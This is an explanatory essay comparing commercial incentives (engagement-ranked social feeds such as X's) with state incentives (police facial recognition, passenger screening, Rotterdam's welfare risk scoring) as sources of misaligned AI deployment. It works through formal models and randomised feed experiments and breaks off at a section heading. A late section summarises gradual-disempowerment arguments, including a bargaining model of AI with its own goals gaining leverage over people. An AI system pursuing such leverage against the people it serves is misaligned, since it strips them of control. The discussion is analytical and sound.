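# Commercial and state incentives as separate sources of misaligned AI deployment

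## How an AI system can serve its operator and fail the people it affects

The operator of an AI system is the company or public body that decides what the system is for. For example, a company runs the software that picks the next video on a phone, and a police force runs the software that checks faces outside a railway station. The operator's aims may not match the interests of the people the system affects. Misaligned deployment is the use of an AI system in a way that serves its operator at those people's expense, even when the system works as designed. Critics usually trace it to either commercial or state incentives. Companies earn more when people use a product for longer, and governments want to detect threats, enforce the law and prevent unrest.

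*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The phrase "AI alignment" usually brings to mind a failure of the first kind, such as a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The paper gives the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement (measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time) on a social network. In one version, Mark is dismayed to discover that the model also increases political polarisation. Direct alignment has failed because he gave the model too narrow a goal. In the other version, he makes the same discovery and carries on. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, but better engineering could help only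 in the first, because in the second Mark is content with what the model does.

Korinek and Balwit describe the harm in such cases as an externality, an effect on other people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation. Surveillance that intrudes on privacy is one of their examples. They ask operators to strike the balance of good and harm that society would choose, not to eliminate every externality, since a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may still be worth having. Any definition of this kind is weak on this point, because societies disagree and no general method exists for turning everyone's conflicting preferences into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. The phrase "at the expense of" is therefore clear in extreme cases but open to argument in those in between, which include many video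 feeds and police cameras.

### How a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why the big platforms' recommender systems are so alike. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about keeping its users happy for years, but neither aim helps much in deciding which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement, such as clicks and replies, can be measured immediately and for every post. The company therefore optimises engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for its actual goal.

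X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published enough of its code to show the steps. The software first gathers candidates, about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, linger over it and so on. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) lists fifteen such actions and combines them in one line:

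score = Σ (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

The software sorts the posts by score, makes some adjustments (to stop one author from filling the page, for example), and shows the ones at the top. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

Which posts a feed promotes depends heavily on the weights given to likes and replies. Bekavac and Mayer recount that, in figures published alongside Twitter's 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. A post with only a 2% chance of a like but a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29, and rank well above the first, though users are five times less likely to like it. This is fine if the replies are friendly,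 but if they are mostly quarrels, the feed fills up with quarrels, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Outsiders can't check which reactions X's ranking system rewards. The 2025 code contains 30 ranking weights, but all are set to zero by default, and X keeps the working values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore see only which reactions X predicts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of lingering from the 2023 formula, because people linger over trashy posts that they would never choose to share. Lingering is on X's 2026 list of predicted actions, but the notes don't give its weight, so outsiders can't tell how much it affects the ranking.

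Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers stand for attention they can sell to advertisers. Ranking by engagement seems to deliver that attention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a Facebook trial of a roughly chronological feed in which time spent fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the trial ended. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

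### How a system flags a person

Security systems follow a different sequence. They collect data on many people, compare or score it, flag a few of them, and act. Live facial recognition is one example. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), officers draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for and put a camera on a van or a lamppost. The software scans the faces of everyone who walks past in real time and sends an alert when one looks enough like a face on the list. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the software deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately.

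Police choose how similar two faces must be for a facial recognition system to report a match. POST, which writes briefings for the UK Parliament, describes this setting as a threshold between 0 and 1, with some police systems using 0.6. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alarms, in which the system flags someone it is not looking for.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition algorithm that two British police forces use. At their settings, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, it had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the list and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of flagging someone who wasn't. The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people in the crowd are on the list. If 60,000 people walk past and ten of them are on it, the police can expect about nine correct alerts and as many as ten false ones, so up to about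 half of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly. If a hundred people in the same crowd were on the list, correct alerts would outnumber false ones by about nine to one.

Security screening usually looks for rare targets, so false matches can far outnumber correct ones. In the European Union's system for screening air passengers, software checks booking records against databases or preset criteria, a person reviews each hit, and national authorities decide what to do about the confirmed ones (Thönnes, 2021). The EU's highest court narrowed the scheme in 2022 but let the automated checks continue with manual review. According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, the court did so while citing the European Commission's own estimate that five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches.

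Other systems use a model instead of a watchlist. The model gives each person a risk score, and officials start with the people who score high. Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients this way to help decide whom to investigate for fraud, according to a story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke.

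Recommendation feeds make far more mistakes than flagging systems. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms. They hardly mind, because they can quickly scroll past a bad recommendation, whereas a mistake by a flagging system can lead to a police stop or a fraud investigation.

### Whose interests come first

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, offer a way to place the two incentives side by side. Their study, which came mostly from Google DeepMind, treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It may favour the agent over the user or over society, which is the runaway model of popular worry. It may favour the user over society, the developer over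 the user, or the developer over society. And it may favour society over the user, as when a technology unduly limits people's freedom for a collective goal. The example they give of such a goal is national security. (They add cases in which a system harms people and benefits nobody, such as a plain malfunction.)

A feed that keeps people scrolling against their own interest favours its operator over its users, and over society if it also damages public debate.

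The security incentive fits less neatly because Gabriel and colleagues were writing about assistants, which have users, and the only user of a police camera is the police. The passer-by is an affected person, a wider term that covers anyone a system acts on, whether or not they chose to use it. It is also unclear whether a state speaks for society. Gabriel and colleagues count states among the developers, with priorities of their own, so a government that watches its critics to stay in office is favouring the developer over society, however it describes the programme. Korinek and Balwit argue that a well-meaning operator who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a dictator, and that the risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct the mistake. Gabriel and colleagues would judge how much favour is "disproportionate" by principles that a society reaches through fair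 deliberation, but few places have held that deliberation about either kind of system.

Criticism of commercial incentives and criticism of state incentives developed separately. The best-known critic of commercial incentives is Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" in a 2014 essay and a 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In her account, Google, and later Facebook, learned to use records of what users do online to predict what they will do next, and to sell those predictions to their paying customers, the advertisers.

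The critique of state surveillance is much older. In the late eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a guard could look into any cell and no prisoner could tell when he was looking. Michel Foucault used it as a model of modern institutions in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), arguing that people who might be watched at any moment start to police themselves. If he was right, surveillance can harm people even when it leads to no false alarms or arrests.

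### Who can leave

Someone who dislikes a feed can close the app, but friends and followers stay behind, and a teenager whose whole class uses one app may not feel there is much choice. Still, people do drift away from a product that holds their attention less well, as the trials of chronological feeds suggest, and the company sees the drop within days and loses money. The company learns from this whether people stay, which is a poor guide to whether the product is good for them. Leaving also doesn't help a person who is harmed by a false rumour spreading on the app and has never had an account.

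People under state surveillance can't escape it by closing an account, as a company's customers can. They can only avoid a street camera by avoiding the street. EU passenger screening covers every flight into or out of the bloc, and a welfare recipient can't switch to another welfare office. Many of these people also don't know that a system has acted on them. British police have to put up signs when they use live facial recognition, but Rotterdam's welfare recipients got no such notice. External auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and the city paused the system in 2021. Lighthouse Reports says that few of the people under investigation realised a machine had scored them.

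People can't contest a decision they don't know about. A government agency that scores people for fraud risk also lacks the warning a company gets when usage falls. The agency hears about the fraud it catches, but a false alarm harms someone who may never learn why they were investigated. Where elections are free, voters can remove a government, but that is a slow remedy for one bad score.

### What each incentive does well

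A business that depends on attention needs people to come back, and this sometimes pushes it to fix its product. YouTube used to rank videos by how often people clicked on them. Uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and in 2012 the company switched to ranking by how long people were likely to watch. Watch time is still a proxy, but a video that everyone abandons after ten seconds no longer does well. Facebook's formula has also given extra weight to posts from people close to the user, which Narayanan interprets as deliberately giving up some short-term engagement for longer-term satisfaction.

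Security is what economists call a public good. A safer street benefits everyone on it, whether or not they paid, so private firms supply too little security and people turn to the state. The UK government's guide gives examples of the benefits. Police used live facial recognition to find registered sex offenders and check that they were keeping to their conditions, and arrested more than 100 who were not. After a concert with a camera van outside, police received no reports of stolen phones, when they would normally expect about 220. The European Commission makes a similar case for passenger screening. In a review covered by eucrim in *Commission: EU PNR Directive Delivered Tangible Results*, the Commission credits the data with exposing suspects whom the police had not known about, and stresses that authorities received only a small fraction of passengers' records for examination.

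Both bodies are defending systems they support, and they chose the examples themselves. The concert was a single event, and the thieves may have been elsewhere that evening. The hundred arrests are stronger evidence, though the guide doesn't say how many of those offenders an ordinary home visit would have caught.

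## Formal models of what each incentive rewards

Companies and police forces can both cite benefits of their systems, so a critic of either has to explain how the incentive leads to harm. One way is to build a formal model, which describes a simplified world in equations so that a reader can follow every step from an operator's aim to somebody's loss. Such a model can prove that a harm is possible under stated assumptions, but not how large the harm is in reality, because whoever builds the model picks the numbers.

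### How a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. Platforms rely mostly on revealed preferences, the wants an observer infers from what people do. They have far less evidence of stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

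In the model, each user has two minds. An impulsive system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a deliberate system 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without stopping to think; otherwise, system 2 can decide to leave the app.

Three properties of the posts determine what happens next. Value is how much system 2 gets from an average post while still interested. Span is the chance, after each post, that system 2 wants another. Moreishness (from "moreish", British English for food that is hard to stop eating) is the chance that a post makes system 1 want another.

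A session then has two phases. At first system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − span) posts on average, and each post brings the user its value, minus whatever she could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After that, system 2 has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as each post hooks system 1. This adds moreishness/(1 − moreishness) posts on average, which bring her nothing and still use up her time. If the time one post takes would be worth 1 unit elsewhere, the totals are:

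posts viewed = 1/(1 − span) + moreishness/(1 − moreishness)

net benefit = (value − 1)/(1 − span) − moreishness/(1 − moreishness)

Moreishness adds to the number of posts viewed exactly what it subtracts from the user's net benefit. Suppose two feeds both have a value of 1.3 and a span of 0.9, so that system 2 wants ten posts on average. The first feed has a moreishness of 0.2, so its user views 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 posts and gets a net benefit of 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. The second has a moreishness of 0.7, so its user views 12.33 posts and gets a net benefit of 0.67. The second feed gets about 20% more engagement but gives its user only about a quarter as much net benefit.

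If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions lengthen to 13 posts at a moreishness of 0.75, where the user's net benefit is zero. Beyond that point, a visit would leave the user worse off, so system 2, which anticipates this, stops opening the app and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove more generally that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

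Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. In the model, the series has a longer span and a lower value. With a span of 0.8 and a value of 2, a user watches five videos and gains 5 units. With a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.2, she watches ten and gains 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it is more moreish than the most useful content, or has a longer span and a lower value, or both.

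Moreishness is not bad in itself, since people often enjoy the posts that hook them. Suppose that value starts at 1.3 and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 of moreishness, with the span still at 0.9. The net benefit then rises from 3 units to 4 as moreishness goes from zero to 0.5, but falls to zero by about 0.87, where engagement peaks. So a platform that raised moreishness to maximize engagement would at first help its users, then eliminate their entire net benefit. Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content "salad", as opposed to "chips".

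The platform in this model earns nothing from advertising and aims only to make its users happy. It can measure how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so it can't distinguish a rise in span from a rise in moreishness. Better intentions at the top of the company wouldn't help without better information. A browser plug-in written by a volunteer to re-rank the feed in the user's interest would make the same mistake if it had only her clicks to go on. Korinek and Balwit's Mark is in the same situation in the version where the harm dismays him.

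Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to get that information. It can ask people after a session whether they are glad of the time they spent. It can count how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because a moreish feed tends to hold some users longer while driving others away. It can also suggest a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave at the break, they were probably no longer there by choice. The profit motive matters once the company has this information. In the two-feed example, a company that cut moreishness from 0.7 to 0.2 would lose about a sixth of the posts each visitor views, along with the advertising between them. A better feed might attract enough additional visitors to make up for the loss, but the company would have to give up revenue first to find out.

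Real users may not behave this way. The model counts only what system 2 wants, so an evening of silly videos that someone enjoyed and slightly regrets counts as a loss. It also assumes that people can predict how much good a visit will do them. Someone who always expects to stay five minutes and stays an hour would keep coming back long after the point when she would quit in the model. And the model's users don't change or affect one another. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that much of the damage comes from this missing feedback, in which people's reactions become the data from which the algorithm learns and the effects then build up across a whole population. How far real feeds depart from what users want has to be measured, and auditors have tried to do this by asking users about the posts they see.

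### Whether a user can train the feed

A user who knows that a feed learns from her behaviour might try to teach it to show her better items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this would require. The feed can offer tempting items, which hold her for longer, or items that do her more good. Her deliberate system 2 decides whether to start an item, but her impulsive system 1 decides how long she stays, so every tempting item she starts strengthens the algorithm's incentive to show her more of them.

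The user can steer the algorithm only by refusing items. If tempting items hold her for 20 minutes and rewarding ones for 10, she has to refuse more than half of the tempting ones before the algorithm gets more of her time by showing rewarding ones. Even the tempting items have some value to her, so she loses something now with each refusal and benefits only later.

Other people's tastes make this harder. If enough users really do prefer the tempting items, the algorithm starts from the assumption that she does too. Refusing is then worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Her horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, has to be longer than

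reward of the better item / (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

A horizon of just over two is enough if the rewards are 1 and 0.5, but it has to be more than ten if they are 1 and 0.9. Distractions nearly as good as what the user came for are therefore the hardest to train away. A user with a shorter horizon gives in and watches whatever the algorithm shows her, which Shirali describes as the algorithm aligning her to its goal.

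A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier. Pressing it is informative because it is a nuisance, and people who like the tempting items wouldn't bother. If the rewards are 1 and 0.9, the tempting items hold a user twice as long, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.05, the horizon she needs drops from ten to six. The mute and block functions on X work a little like this.

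Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers how they are behaving. Real users often don't know what an item is worth to them, which would make correcting the feed harder. Even if both assumptions hold, users have to correct the feed themselves, and the operator can make that easier or harder through the design of a button.

### When an agency should flag someone

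A police force or a border agency doesn't need anyone to stay longer. It has to decide whom to stop, and it can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose its software estimates a probability p that a person is a threat. If the agency flags that person, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a real threat. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

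(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and this rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule, in which correct decisions can have costs too. Under this rule, it can make sense to act on something that is probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

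An agency that follows the rule has to assign a loss to each of the two mistakes, and it feels its own losses most directly. If a false alarm takes a few minutes of an officer's time, counted as 1 unit, and a missed threat brings 999 units of damage and blame, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The person wrongly stopped is also harmed, by the fright, a missed train or perhaps a frozen benefit payment. If including that harm raises the loss from a false alarm to 50 units, the threshold rises to 50/1,049, or about 4.8%.

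The agency would flag anyone whose probability of being a threat is between 0.1% and 4.8%, while a decision-maker who counted the harm to people wrongly flagged would leave them alone. For a person with a 1% probability, the agency compares an expected loss of 0.99 from flagging with 9.99 from letting them go, so it flags them. Including the harm raises the expected loss from flagging to 49.5, so the other decision-maker would let them go. The software is equally accurate in both cases, and nobody at the agency has to wish the person ill. The harm is an externality in Korinek and Balwit's sense.

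A low threshold doesn't prove that deployment is misaligned, though, because people injured in an attack also bear costs that don't fall on the agency. If those costs raised C_miss fifty-fold as well, to 49,950, the threshold would return to exactly 0.1%. As Elkan points out, multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged. So the agency sets the threshold too low only if it discounts harm to people it wrongly suspects more heavily than harm to victims. The formula can't show whether it does, but there is some reason to expect this, because victims of an attack are visible and people under needless suspicion usually aren't.

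*Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (Dragu, 2011) models a contest between an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organisation in which each side takes account of the other, whereas the flagging rule treats the number of threats as fixed. In Dragu's model, reducing privacy protections doesn't always make an attack less likely, but the agency wants less privacy even when this harms security. Governments rely on the agency's expertise when they decide how much privacy to allow, so the advice they get is biased towards less privacy.

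### Why rare targets change the sums

As with the British police cameras, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. For example, cameras across a large city might scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. If the system detects 90% of the wanted people and falsely flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so a person it flags has roughly an 8% chance of being wanted.

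These figures are also illustrative. At the highest false-alarm rate in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the same crowd would produce about 167 wrong flags instead of 1,000, which is still more than the 90 correct ones.

An 8% chance is above both thresholds, so in this crowd the agency and the more considerate decision-maker would both act on the alerts. If the crowd contained only ten wanted people, there would be nine correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, and the chance that any one flag was correct would fall to 0.9%. The agency would keep acting on the alerts, since 0.9% is well above its 0.1% threshold, but a decision-maker with a threshold of 4.8% would switch the cameras off or demand stronger matches. The conflict between the agency and the public therefore grows as the target gets rarer, and terrorists are much rarer than people with an outstanding warrant.

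The probability that a positive result is correct depends on the share of positives in the population, which is easy to miss when testing a system. Elkan proves a formula for converting this probability from one share to another. Suppose a developer tests a face-matching program on pictures in which half of the faces are on the watchlist, and finds that matches of a certain strength are right 90% of the time. In a crowd where one person in 10,000 is on the list, a match of the same strength is right about 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 alerts. A buyer who saw only the test result would expect nine out of ten alerts to be right.

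### What corrects each operator

Losing customers is the main corrective for a company, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it comes late, because a user leaves only when a visit is worth less to her than doing something else. With a value of 1.3 and a span of 0.9, the best possible feed gives her 3 units of benefit, and the platform can eliminate all 3 before she leaves. Competition may make her leave sooner if a rival offers a feed worth 2 and her friends use it too. Real users also differ, and those with better alternatives leave sooner, which gives some warning to a company that tracks its visitor numbers.

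Still, the option to leave limits how far a user's net benefit can fall. If the same user couldn't leave and moreishness rose to 0.9, her net benefit would be 3 − 9 = −6, and it could fall further. People under a street camera are in a similar position. They depend on votes, courts and budgets, which influence the agency by changing the costs it has to consider.

Elections may worsen the agency's incentives, because about 1,000 people in the crowd of a million experience a false alarm, but everybody hears about an attack that the police failed to stop. If fear of the next election doubles the weight the agency gives a miss, from 999 times that of a false alarm to 1,998 times, its threshold halves to 0.05% and it flags more people. Governments may also want to watch people if they believe surveillance reduces protest, an effect that researchers have tried to measure for facial recognition.

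Dragu and Polborn (2015), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, model a government under electoral pressure to provide security. When the government is free to choose any policy, stronger demands for security may lead it to provide less. Under an explicit legal limit on its counterterrorism powers, the same demands always increase security. They conclude that officials who want wide discretion should have to show that it produces the security they promise. The model is too simplified to determine where a real limit should go, but it undermines the common assumption that each legal protection must reduce safety.

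Courts can raise the agency's cost of a false alarm. If a court made the agency pay 49 units to everyone it wrongly flagged, C_false would rise from 1 to 50 and the threshold to 4.8%, even if the agency cared nothing for the people involved. But if only one in ten of those people sued, the expected payment would be 4.9 units and the threshold about 0.6%. Secrecy weakens the courts as a corrective, even where the law is generous, because people may not know they have grounds to sue.

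A tight budget also helps, though more crudely. If officers have time to check only 200 of the 1,090 people the system flags, they will probably start with the strongest matches, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. This protection lasts only while checks take a lot of staff time, because an agency that automates them can follow up every weak match.

### When operators need people less

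All of these correctives depend on the operator needing something from people, such as their attention, money, work or votes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that advanced AI could reduce this need in the economy and in government at the same time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that they would stop doing so once machines could supply both.

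In the economic part of the argument, businesses replace workers and then managers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose their wages and their say in what the economy produces. In the political part, the state has had to listen to citizens partly because its revenue depends on their work. A government that could tax AI companies instead would have less reason to represent anyone else. Each change makes the other harder to resist. People without economic power have less influence over the government that might have protected their incomes, and a government with powerful AI can shape culture and behaviour in ways that make it harder for people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designer wouldn't be enough, because all this can happen without anyone planning it, even if every system does what its designers intended.

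The main objection is that some people would still be in charge. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that if human labour loses its value, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it. The most powerful states and companies would have perhaps a few dozen leaders, who could foresee their loss of control with the help of honest AI advisers and agree to prevent it. Davidson concludes that the convincing scenarios either depend on AI that is misaligned in the usual sense or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. He also expects a slow process to leave time for a response.

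Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose influence, but it is much less reassuring about misaligned deployment. Davidson accepts that markets and competition could lead to AI systems faithfully serving a small group of owners and officials at everyone else's expense, without anyone setting out to seize power. That would be misaligned deployment on a very large scale. Owning shares wouldn't necessarily protect the rest of the population, because shareholders rely on the state to enforce their claims, and the state would need its citizens less than before.

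Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on different grounds. He argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and fight over it, which could make the path branch or reverse. He supports this with historical analogies, such as how politics and public opinion have shaped weapons technology. He treats these as guides to what might happen, so they don't show that resistance would succeed. He also thinks major social conflict could itself be one of the dangers.

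Mohseni's model helps show what resistance would have to achieve. It treats people and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Each side is guaranteed only what it would have if the talks broke down, which for people may be less than they had before AI. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave people worse off than before. Mohseni mostly writes about AI with its own goals, but adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. In that case, the model describes the public bargaining with companies and governments.

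Suppose that people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that keeping them at work takes no more than that. If the other side cares nothing for them, a deal can benefit both only while AI alone would produce less than 70% of what it can produce with human help. Above that level, the other side would give up more by handing over the 30% than it would gain from people's help. Once AI needs no human help, people can keep their old standard of living only if they can cause a loss of more than 30% of output by refusing to cooperate. Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the harm people can do to it shrinks as a share of what it produces. If both assumptions are right, the strikes, boycotts and lost elections that Jedlička expects would have to come early, while operators still had that much to lose.

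## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Researchers measure how a real feed affects people by assigning users at random to one of two versions and comparing the groups afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who choose different feeds may already differ in age, education or interest in politics, and a simple comparison would confuse those differences with the feed's effect.

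### Turning the algorithm off

The best-known early trials came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. One trial, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a sample of consenting users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. Their political attitudes, political knowledge and feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

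Companion trials that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, didn't change political attitudes either, according to the summary that accompanies the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. These trials showed what happens when people who are used to an algorithm stop using it. That may be quite different from what would have happened if they had never had it, so the results don't rule out a larger effect of feed algorithms on politics.

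### Turning it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions without X's cooperation. In 2023 X let users choose between a "For you" tab, which an algorithm ranked, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. The polling firm YouGov recruited active users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two tabs and paid them a few dollars to stay there for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

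Before the trial, 76% of the participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers could compare people they told to switch feeds with people they told to stay. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
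| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are larger than chance would easily explain. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the survey answers into indexes and measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of all the policy and news questions by 0.12 in a conservative direction. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with, how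 warmly they felt about each party, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

The shift is small, but the combined index would rarely move that far by chance. The estimate comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, too few to show reliably whose views changed most. The data suggest that Republicans' and independents' views changed most and Democrats' hardly changed.

### Why switching off changed so little

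Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and liberal posts were about 3% more likely.

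People who were new to the algorithm started to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, and those accounts then also appeared in their "Following" tab. Gauthier and colleagues checked what that tab would have contained for each person, whichever feed they were using. After seven weeks on the algorithm, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the tab's posts than they did for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching to chronological order at that point would therefore not have restored the old feed.

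This explains how the X and Meta results can both be right. Most people on Facebook in 2020 had used its algorithm for a long time and had presumably already followed the pages and people it suggested. Switching them to chronological order rearranged posts from those same sources. The explanation also fits trials in which people left a platform and so lost touch with every account they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

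Another possible explanation is that people who seek out the chronological setting like to be in control and react differently to the same posts. The researchers got the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Nobody has shown that switching the algorithm on would have changed minds on Facebook, either. Following an algorithm's suggestions also doesn't necessarily narrow what people see. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit from the 2022 midterm elections in which networks built from Twitter's suggestions were less politically uniform than networks built from social endorsement.

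If the explanation is right, an off switch would do little for long-standing users but more for someone opening a new account.

### The engagement motive and the owner's politics

Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the trial began, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. A feed that moves people to the right therefore raises the suspicion that he had the ranking tuned to suit his politics. If he did, the motive would be persuasion rather than advertising revenue or state security, and an owner with that motive may be willing to lose money.

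The trial can't settle this, because it measured what the algorithm did, not why. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. Their own data show the algorithm promoting liberal activists as well as conservative ones. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement on a platform where the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative.

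An older tilt doesn't rule out a newer one on top of it. Even among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 9.3% in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, and engagement alone may or may not account for the difference. To find out, researchers would need the unpublished ranking weights from before and after the change of owner. The answer would affect the choice of remedy, because rules that make engagement less profitable would do little to restrain an owner who wanted influence.

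An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, tested engagement ranking without the platform owner's influence. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, including a chronological feed and one that ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the big platforms do. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more. Nobody had designed this feed to push a political line, so ranking by engagement is enough to increase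 outrage and political content. The experiment does not show whether it is also enough to tilt a feed to one political side, and Bluesky is poorly suited to testing for the tilt that appeared on X because its users lean left.

### Changing what the algorithm favours

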